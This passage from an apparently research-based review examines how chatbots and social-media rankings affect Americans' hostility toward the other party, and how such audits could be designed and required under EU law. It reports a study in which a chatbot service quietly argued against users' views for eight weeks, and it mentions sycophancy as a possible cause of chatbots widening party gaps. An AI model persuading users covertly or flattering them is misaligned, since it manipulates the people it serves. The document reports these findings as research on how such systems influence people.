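The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After five minutes with either an out-party chatbot or the cats-and-dogs chatbot, 1,069 people chose between talking to a real out-party supporter for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes, and then had to do what they had chosen. Of those who had used the out-party chatbot, 67 per cent chose the conversation, compared with 61 per cent of those who had used the other one. The difference is small, but it is harder to explain as an attempt to please the researchers than a higher rating would be.

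The final experiment tested whether the warmth lasts. Among 1,104 Democrats, five minutes with a Republican chatbot raised warmth by 9.8 degrees compared with the cats-and-dogs group. A week later, the difference among the 924 who returned was 1.0 degree, which could easily be due to chance. An analysis of people's rank order, which handles the many ratings near zero better, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained.

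### How an inaccurate chatbot can correct people

The researchers also gave the same six statements to the chatbots from the second experiment, to compare the chatbots with the voters they were playing. A score of 5 means strong agreement with the pro-environmental statements.

| | Republicans' views | Democrats' views |
|---|---|---|
| Average of their own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Other party's average guess | 2.16 | 3.96 |
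| Answer of the chatbot playing them | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Average error of individual guesses before the chat | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average error of individual guesses after the chat | 1.05 | 0.54 |

Democrats underestimated Republicans' agreement with the statements by 1.49 SD. They thought the average Republican disagreed, but the average Republican moderately agreed. Republicans misjudged Democrats' agreement by only 0.24 SD. Both chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented, the Republican one by 0.64 points and the Democratic one by 0.43.

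The Republican chatbot helped Democrats because their guesses were even further off than the chatbot was. Republicans also improved, even though their average guess was only 0.19 points out and the Democratic chatbot was out by 0.43. Their average was that close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Individual Republicans were wrong by 0.70 points on average, so many of them could still learn from the chatbot.

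As in the earlier example about background checks, the same chatbots could mislead people who were already nearly right. The next table uses the chatbots' measured answers and four invented users, who each move halfway towards the chatbot's answer.

| User | Guess before | Guess after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat with a poor guess | 2.16 | 2.62 | 1.57 | 1.11 |
| Democrat with a good guess | 3.40 | 3.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
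| Republican with a poor guess | 3.00 | 3.79 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| Republican with a good guess | 4.30 | 4.44 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

A guess between the chatbot's answer and the truth gets worse with any move towards the chatbot's answer. A guess on the other side of the truth can also get worse if the user moves too far past the truth. For instance, if a Democrat who guessed 3.80 moved halfway to the Republican chatbot's answer, their error would grow from 0.07 points to 0.29. If all Democrats moved halfway, the chatbot would make every guess between 3.08 and about 3.95 less accurate.

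To predict the result correctly, an auditor would have needed to measure the errors of individual users. If she had measured only the chatbots, she would have found two exaggerated portraits and might have expected harm. If she had compared those portraits with each party's average guess, she would have expected harm to Republicans. She would also need to repeat the measurement for each topic, because these figures cover only environmental attitudes, and people may be better informed than the chatbot about other topics.

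The questionnaire may also poorly reflect what the chatbots wrote in conversation. Another model classified only 1.5 per cent of their messages as reinforcing a stereotype of the party. The Republican chatbot typically said it cared about the environment but wanted to balance it against jobs and growth, which may have sounded more moderate than its score of 3.08.

### Did the information make people warmer?

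The researchers think synthetic contact works mainly by giving people information that contradicts their stereotypes. A model scored 4,012 conversations from four of the experiments, and the out-party chatbots differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbot more in how far they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly or empathetic they were. But this comparison can't settle the matter, because a chatbot that talks about pets represents no party, and the scoring instructions required the lowest mark for contradicting stereotypes in such conversations.

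Among people who talked to out-party chatbots, Democrats whose guesses improved more also tended to become warmer toward the other party, with a correlation of 0.22. Among Republicans the correlation was −0.01, yet they warmed by about 3.5 degrees. At least for Republicans, something other than a corrected belief must have caused the change.

One possible explanation is the chatbot's manner. For the fourth and fifth experiments, the researchers instructed it to be warm and self-deprecating, to admit where its own side gets things wrong and to mention shared values where they came up naturally. This made it a likeable partisan rather than a typical one, and the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues found that meeting likeable opponents is among the best ways to reduce animosity. The third experiment used plainer instructions and still found a gap of 12 degrees, so the more likeable manner can't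 be the whole explanation either.

### Separating the party from the opinion

Supporters of the other party usually hold different opinions too, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the party or the disagreement. Kim and colleagues therefore varied their chatbot's party and opinion independently. Participants wrote a statement of their view on an issue, and GPT-4.1 agreed or disagreed with it in up to four exchanges. Before and after the conversation, participants rated both parties and estimated how far each party's supporters would agree with the statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

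The table compares three of the conversations with the fourth, in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the study's other estimates.

| Chatbot | In-party warmth (degrees) | Out-party warmth (degrees) | Affective polarisation (degrees) | Perceived gap between the parties (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-party, disagrees | −2.3 | about +0.9 | −3.1 | −4.6 |
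| Out-party, agrees | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Out-party, disagrees | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 | about −0.9 |

All three conversations reduced affective polarisation, but a disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party did so mainly by making participants like that party less. The effect of the disagreeing out-party chatbot is doubtful. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The researchers also suspect that some of the effect came from the instruction to stay civil.

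The chatbot that played a supporter of the other party and agreed with the participant had the largest effects, but the researchers had assigned it to agree, so its agreement was no evidence of what real voters think. If a Democrat writes that the government should ban assault rifles, and a chatbot playing a Republican agrees, she may conclude that Republicans' views are closer to hers than she thought, and like them better for it, even if her original estimate was right. A chatbot might therefore make people friendlier towards the other party by misinforming them about it.

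At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered the questions again in what looked like an unrelated survey. The estimated gain in out-party warmth from talking to an out-party chatbot that agreed with them had shrunk from 4.3 degrees to 0.5. The reduction in perceived distance between the out-party's view and their own shrank proportionally less, from 11.3 points to 4.6, but was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The only clear lasting effect was among people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party, who still placed that party 3.9 points further from their own position than the comparison group did.

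Participants were also less satisfied with these conversations than people who talked with an ally who agreed with them. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.3 points lower when an opponent agreed with them and 0.8 points lower when an ally disagreed. They also trusted AI less afterwards. A company that trains its chatbot on user ratings would have little reason to offer such conversations.

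### Debating, discussing and listening

Chatbots can also affect hostility without playing a party supporter. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 Americans argued with GPT-5.1 about issues such as postal voting, while another 58 wrote essays. Some people argued for their own view and others had to argue against it, and the chatbot always took the opposite side. The chatbot tried to win in the debate version and looked for common ground in the discussion version. The researchers measured how much better people thought of those who shared their view on the issue than of those who opposed it.

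That difference shrank by 0.21 SD more among people who defended their own view than among those who argued against it. Whether the chatbot debated or discussed made little difference for people defending their own view, but discussion worked better than debate by 0.26 SD for those arguing against it. One explanation is that people benefit from hearing the other side's case, even in a combative tone. People arguing against their own view instead heard the chatbot defend what they already believed. About 17 per cent of the people told to do this argued for their own side anyway, which may have weakened the effects in that group.

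The evidence that a chatbot was needed is weaker. Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the chatbot softened more than those who wrote essays, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and very few people wrote essays. When participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new issue, their hostility towards opponents had rebounded.

*Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots argued against participants' most polarised views. Chatbots that used active listening and acknowledged what participants said reduced dislike of human opponents more than chatbots that did not. This need not contradict the debate experiment, because a chatbot can argue hard to win and still show that it has understood the other person.

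Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that a chatbot's effects on polarisation were still present after a month, which is unusual in this literature. But the chatbot improved only some measures of affective polarisation, so the lasting change may have been in people's positions on the issues. Overall, it reduced polarisation about as well as paid human persuaders or a plain text, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the arguments and does not require a conversation.

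### What if people think the chatbot is biased?

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's side and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who were not warned, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, among those who were. The share who completely reversed their view was 34 per cent without the warning and 22 per cent with it.

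A general warning that AI systems can be biased made no detectable difference, so people seem to react to the suggestion that the chatbot favours their opponents rather than to the idea of bias itself. People who saw the strongest warning still paid attention, and they wrote more and argued back more.

The study did not test beliefs about the other party. In the synthetic-contact experiments, participants knew the chatbot represented their opponents and became warmer toward them anyway. Perhaps people accept an open partisan as a source on what partisans think, but resist a supposedly neutral adviser they suspect of taking sides. An experiment could test this by having the same chatbot describe Republicans to Democrats, once as a Republican and once as a neutral assistant.

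### From paid conversations to everyday use

No published study seems to have measured how ordinary chatbot use affects what people believe or feel about the other party's supporters. The experiments differ from ordinary use because researchers chose the chatbot's role, paid participants and usually asked about their feelings within minutes of a short conversation.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. This is a particular risk when one group talks to a political opponent and the other talks about pets. The risk is lower in Kim and colleagues' study, because everyone discussed politics with a partisan chatbot and could not easily tell which version the researchers expected to work. Zhu and colleagues told participants that they were helping to collect AI training data. Both studies still found effects, so guessing is unlikely to explain all of the immediate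 warming. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the fading could mean either that a real change wore off or that the situation had shaped participants' answers.

People rarely have conversations like these on their own. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million real conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them, using a definition broad enough to include help with a complaint to a government agency. Most users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few expressed an opinion. The conversations come from public collections and may not be typical, but at that rate someone who had ten conversations a week would have about twenty a year with any political content. Presumably only some of those would touch on what the other party's supporters are like.

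Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide the best evidence on how this scarcity affects a chatbot's influence, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used the ordinary version, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

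The single conversation, an open attempt to persuade, moved opinions by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved them by 0.034 SD. Even after the researchers added prompts about economics to the service, 40 per cent of the people with the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This explains at most part of the difference, because if the effect came only from the other 60 per cent, it would average about 0.057 SD among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the single conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

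Velez and colleagues measured a policy opinion, so their result does not carry over directly to feelings about a party. They chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas many partisans have disliked the other party for years. On the other hand, a user who asks why Republicans oppose a law wants an answer, so the chatbot does not have to offer one unprompted. The study's participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so even this study did not observe entirely ordinary use.

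*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared posts and comments on Reddit's largest political forum from the months around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those from the same months a year earlier, nearly 6.9 million in all. After the release, liberal and conservative users' vocabulary moved slightly further apart, by about 0.003 in each direction on a scale from −1 to 1, while toxicity and hostility fell. Comments that software identified as written by ChatGPT tended to echo the post they answered. The study describes the fall in hostility as lower affective polarisation, but it measured only the text. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a reply may post something more polite than she would have written and still dislike the other party as much as before.

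## How should an audit be designed, and who is able to run one?

Re-ranked feeds moved people by about 0.03 standard deviations, and so did eight weeks of quiet persuasion by a chatbot. An experiment needs thousands of participants to detect an effect that small.

### How many people does an experiment need?

In an experiment with two groups of equal size, each group needs this many people:

n = 2 × (1 − ρ²) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

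Here d is the effect in standard deviations, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between people's answers before and after the experiment. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from a power of 80 per cent, which means four in five such experiments would detect the effect if it is real.

| Effect (SD) | People per group, no baseline survey | People per group, baseline correlates at 0.8 |
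|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.36 | 120 | 44 |

The last row shows the effect size that Velez and colleagues found for one openly persuasive conversation. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

A baseline survey helps because most people who strongly disliked the other party in September still do in January. If earlier answers correlate with later ones at 0.8, they account for 64 per cent (0.8²) of the variation between people in the later answers, and researchers can remove that part from the comparison.

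These figures count only people who answer the final survey. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, about 40 per cent of participants did so. At that rate, researchers who need 6,300 final answers per group would have to enrol about 15,800 people in each.

### What can a null result rule out?

The same formula gives the smallest effect a completed study could reliably have detected. When the groups differ in size, 1 ÷ n₁ + 1 ÷ n₂ replaces 2 ÷ n. Stray and colleagues had 2,729 people in the control group and roughly 6,700 across the five rankers, with about 1,400 per ranker. Even if everyone had answered every survey and the baseline correlated at 0.8, the study would have had 80 per cent power only for effects of at least 0.038 SD for all rankers combined and 0.055 SD for a single ranker.

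On those assumptions, a ranker's estimate had to reach about 0.039 SD to be statistically significant. A ranker with a true effect of 0.03 could reach that threshold only if chance inflated its estimate. The two significant estimates, 0.042 and 0.044, may therefore be exaggerated. The three non-significant estimates do not show that those rankers had no effect. For example, Diverse Approval's estimated reduction was 0.011, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a reduction of 0.05 to an increase of almost 0.03.

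To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.03 SD, and conclude that the effect is negligible only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03 SD. If the true effect is zero, an experiment needs about 19,000 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing, or about 6,900 with the same baseline survey. The 2020 study that paid people to leave Facebook would have failed this test, because its confidence interval extended well beyond 0.03 SD.

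### Treating a few people or everyone

A large sample does not help if the experiment measures the wrong thing. For example, changing only a few people's feeds can understate the effect of changing everyone's, especially if those people then share fewer insults with friends in the control group.

One remedy is to assign whole communities, such as universities or towns, to the same ranking. This is expensive because members of a community resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of:

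1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of participants in each community, and r is the share of the variation in answers that lies between communities. With 100 participants per community and an r of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so the experiment needs almost three times as many people. Researchers can also give the new feed to 10 per cent of people in some communities and 90 per cent in others. If people who kept the old feed differ between the two kinds of community, the new feed has affected people who never used it.

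Creators such as politicians are harder to study because they write for their whole audience. If a test changes the ranking for only 2,000 of a politician's million followers, she has little reason to write differently. A platform could instead introduce the ranking in some countries first and compare what politicians post there with what they post elsewhere. When a company announces a ranking change, outsiders could compare politicians' posts before and after it, and check whether the same politicians also changed their posts on another platform. A new ranking should mainly affect posts on the platform that introduced it, while a scandal should affect posts on both.

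### Missing people and missing screens

Dropout can create a false effect. Suppose a group rates the other party at 20 degrees on average, and the 5 per cent who rate it at zero leave because the new feed annoys them. The average rises to about 21 degrees although nobody has changed their mind. That is a large error when the real effects are only 1 or 2 degrees.

Researchers should survey everyone they assigned, including people who have removed the extension, and compare how many people leave each group and what views they held at the start. They should also calculate how extreme the missing answers would have to be to cancel the result. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed, which is reassuring, but they could still differ in ways the surveys did not measure.

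A browser extension doesn't change what participants see in their phone apps. If it changes only half of what a person sees, and the effect is proportional to the share changed, the measured effect is half as large and the experiment needs four times as many people to detect it. Participants can share their phones' screen-time records to show how much of their use the experiment missed. Changing the feed in the mobile app too would be better, but this usually requires the platform's help.

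Researchers can make the aim of a chatbot study harder to guess by having the control group discuss a different political subject with the same chatbot. A later survey that seems unrelated to the experiment also helps, as does measuring behaviour. At the end, researchers should ask participants what they thought the study was about.

### Too many outcomes, changing systems and faulty labels

A study that tests ten independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive if there are no real effects. Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three, which would rarely happen by chance alone. But they report the fall in affective polarisation as significant only at the 5 per cent level, and the simplest correction for ten outcomes would require the 0.5 per cent level. The result would be stronger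 if they had named affective polarisation as the single main outcome.

The system may change during the study, as Facebook's ranking did in 2020. A concurrent control group keeps the comparison between groups valid, but the result then applies to a mixture of versions. Researchers should record the date of every feed or answer, and the system version where they can find it. They can also run a few identical scripted accounts, or ask a chatbot the same questions every day, so that a sudden change in the output reveals an unannounced update.

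If researchers know how often a labelling model makes mistakes, they can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The model in the earlier example catches 90 per cent of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If it flags 13.5 per cent of a feed, the true share of hostile posts is (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 10 per cent. This correction works only if the error rates come from posts like those in the study, so people from both parties should label a random sample of posts from the recorded feeds.

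A labelling error can also change the feed. In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, the model that classified the videos also determined which ones each account watched and liked. If it misclassified a joke about a politician as support, the account would like the video, and TikTok might recommend more of the same. A second model can recheck the labels afterwards, but it can't undo any effect the errors had on the feed.

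### What can simulated people add?

Auditors use scripted accounts and chatbot personas as artificial users to measure how a real system behaves. Some researchers go further and simulate the people whose feelings they want to study. In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization*, Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to simulate 77 pairs, each with one Democrat and one Republican. The pairs discussed either the meaning of life or immigration, and answered thermometer questions before and after.

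| Average change in warmth towards the other party (degrees) | Meaning of life | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Democrats | +6.4 | +6.0 |
| Simulated Republicans | +1.0 | +1.1 |

The simulation followed a 2023 experiment by Rossiter and Carlson with real people, which also found more warmth after conversations. Malvicini and colleagues did not aim for an exact replication and present the simulation as a demonstration of their software. The difference between Democrats and Republicans could come from how Gemini portrays them, so the result does not show that Democrats are easier to win over.

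Running more simulated conversations would give a more precise estimate of what Gemini writes, but it would not make Gemini's output a better predictor of what people do.

Simulations are still useful before an experiment. They can reveal a confusing question, a bug in the ranking software or a chatbot that drifts from its assigned role. Researchers can also use them to explore what might happen if every user and creator had a new feed, which a small experiment can't show. But such a forecast deserves little trust unless the same simulation has already predicted the results of experiments that could not have been in its model's training data, including some that found no effect.

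### When is an influence a distortion?

Even a perfect experiment shows only that a system changed people. To call the change a distortion, an auditor needs a standard for what they should have believed or felt instead. For a perception gap, survey answers provide that standard.

A thermometer rating has no correct value. Someone may dislike a party because she misunderstands its supporters, or because she understands them well and thinks the policies they support would harm her family. If a feed hid accurate reports that a party's politicians had tried to stop votes being counted, users might like the party more and affective polarisation would fall, but few people would call that an improvement. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that reducing polarisation raises ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it.

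Researchers can judge a chatbot's effect on opinions against a fair process for forming them, so they don't have to decide which opinions are right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the survey again. A chatbot does better on the benchmark if it moves opinions in the same direction as this process.

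The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of participants discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. The proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations, but not after the travel conversations. The six models did not differ significantly in their effects on opinion.

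Matching average shifts can hide opposite effects on polarisation, as this invented example on a scale from 0 to 10 shows.

| | Before | After deliberation | After chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' support | 7 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Republicans' support | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average support | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gap between the parties | 4 | 3 | 6 |

In the hypothetical example, the chatbot produces the same average support as deliberation but drives the parties apart. The real difference between the chatbot and deliberation was smaller but in the same direction. Deliberation narrowed the gap between the parties' opinions by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations had no significant effect on it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain this, but they did not test it.

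The researchers also raise several objections to using deliberative polls as a benchmark. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefings, and no choice is completely neutral. The polls go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. If a chatbot informed people better than a deliberative poll does, it would look worse for disagreeing with the poll.

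The comparison has other weaknesses. A correlation shows whether the chatbot and the poll moved opinions in similar directions, but a chatbot that moved people ten times as far could score just as well. About half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, a subject on which a chatbot is not a neutral adviser. The benchmark also has no questions about what the other party's supporters are like. It is most useful for detecting chatbots that consistently move people the opposite way from deliberation, and researchers should find out why when this happens. Hewitt and colleagues themselves say developers should not train models to score well on it.

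### Who can run which audit?

Some of the best designs are available only to the companies whose systems need auditing.

| Who | What they can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Change the ranking for any users or creators, including on phones | The company decides what to test and publish |
| Invited academics | Run large experiments with the company's data | The company chooses the partners and can limit the questions |
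| Independent researchers | Re-rank volunteers' desktop feeds, run scripted accounts and test chatbots | They can't change a whole network and miss most phone use |
| Regulators | Demand internal documents and data, and order changes | They can act only on risks the law covers |

Independent researchers can audit chatbots more easily than feeds. They can send a chatbot thousands of questions, or pay people to talk to it, without the company's help. But they lack records of ordinary conversations and of the user ratings that shaped the model.

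### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders the strongest legal claim to such information. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that reach 10 per cent of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their design and algorithms, including harm to civic discourse and elections. The law does not list affective polarisation as a risk, but a researcher could argue that such polarisation harms civic discourse. The services must also offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

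The law also requires independent audits, but unlike the experiments described here, these check whether a company has met its legal duties, not whether its feed changes what people think of their opponents. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that the risk assessments and audits do not establish whether companies keep users safe. They found that child safety dominated this year's reports. Auditors can be critical, though. One rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

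The Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) entitles them, including those at non-profit organisations, to data that is already publicly accessible on a service. Article 40(4) covers internal data, which could include records of what a platform showed its users, but a national regulator must first approve the researchers. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the detailed rules for this second route in July 2025. The Commission and national regulators met the companies in May 2026 to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

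The Commission has already enforced researchers' right to access public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). X had applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews of applications and set tight quotas. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms can't refuse researchers because of their location or affiliation, or use contracts to ban them from collecting public data automatically. The decision should also help American universities that study risks in the EU.

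X's access problems may not be over. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix them and gave the company until January 2027 to do so. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall.

Other recent cases concern the systems' effects on users, but not political effects. In November 2026 the European Commission told TikTok to change its feed because the feed risked drawing children and vulnerable users into harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The following month, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) set out its preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed how likely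 and severe the risk from scam advertisements was, and had failed to learn from its earlier assessments. The Commission could apply the same test to a platform that had never measured whether its ranking promotes hostility between parties.

### Does the law cover chatbots?

The Digital Services Act now covers at least part of ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance, so as of December 2026 OpenAI does not yet have to meet the additional duties that come with the designation.

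It is less clear whether the duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The Commission has not settled whether it does. If Vermeulen and Lemoine are right, approved researchers could request internal data on how ChatGPT describes political groups. The right to public data would help less, because most conversations are private.

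A chatbot with fewer users, or one without a search function, may fall outside these rules. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, notes that the law has no separate category for large AI services.

### The position in the United States

American researchers had no comparable general right to platform data when the Commission fined X. Senators had proposed such a right in 2021 in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress had not passed the bill. Researchers who study American users have therefore needed a company's invitation or had to collect the data themselves.

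According to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*, the US government has announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the EU's decision to fine X. If he succeeds, researchers could lose that decision, which is the clearest statement so far of what platforms must let them see. European law also requires research to concern risks in the EU, so it does not help with a study purely about Democrats and Republicans.

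### A protocol for a feed

This design tests whether a feed's ranking changes what people believe and feel about the other party.

1. Register the comparison feed, one main outcome and the smallest effect that matters. For example, the main outcome could be the error in people's estimates of the other party's views.
2. Survey supporters of both parties about their own views, including people who never post. Then ask participants to estimate those views and rate each party separately.
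3. Assign participants at random to the usual ranking or one that moves hostile political posts down, with the same loading time. To detect 0.03 SD, plan for at least 6,300 final answers per group.
4. Record what both groups see, how much they use their phones and every known change to the platform. Have people from both parties check a sample of the labels.
5. Run the new ranking for at least three months. Survey everyone at the end and again a month after the old ranking returns, including people who dropped out.
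6. Report the estimates and ratings with their confidence intervals, and use an equivalence test before calling an effect negligible.

To estimate what would happen if everyone had the new feed, a platform would have to repeat the experiment with whole communities.

### A protocol for a chatbot

A chatbot audit can first test the answers and then test what they do to people.

1. Run the accuracy audit described earlier, asking each question as a neutral user, a Democrat and a Republican to see how much the answers change.
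2. Ask the intended users the same questions, and compare their errors with the chatbot's to predict who would become more or less accurate.
3. Assign people at random to ask the ordinary chatbot about the other party, read a short text with accurate survey figures, or discuss an unrelated political subject with the same chatbot. Do not tell the chatbot to play a partisan or to be especially friendly.
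4. Measure people's estimates and their warmth towards each party immediately, then again a month later in a separate survey. To detect a lasting effect of 0.10 SD between two groups, plan for about 565 people in each to answer the later survey, assuming that baseline answers still correlate with it at 0.8.
5. With users' consent, examine a sample of their ordinary conversations to find out how often the subject comes up. Repeat the first two steps whenever the company changes the model.
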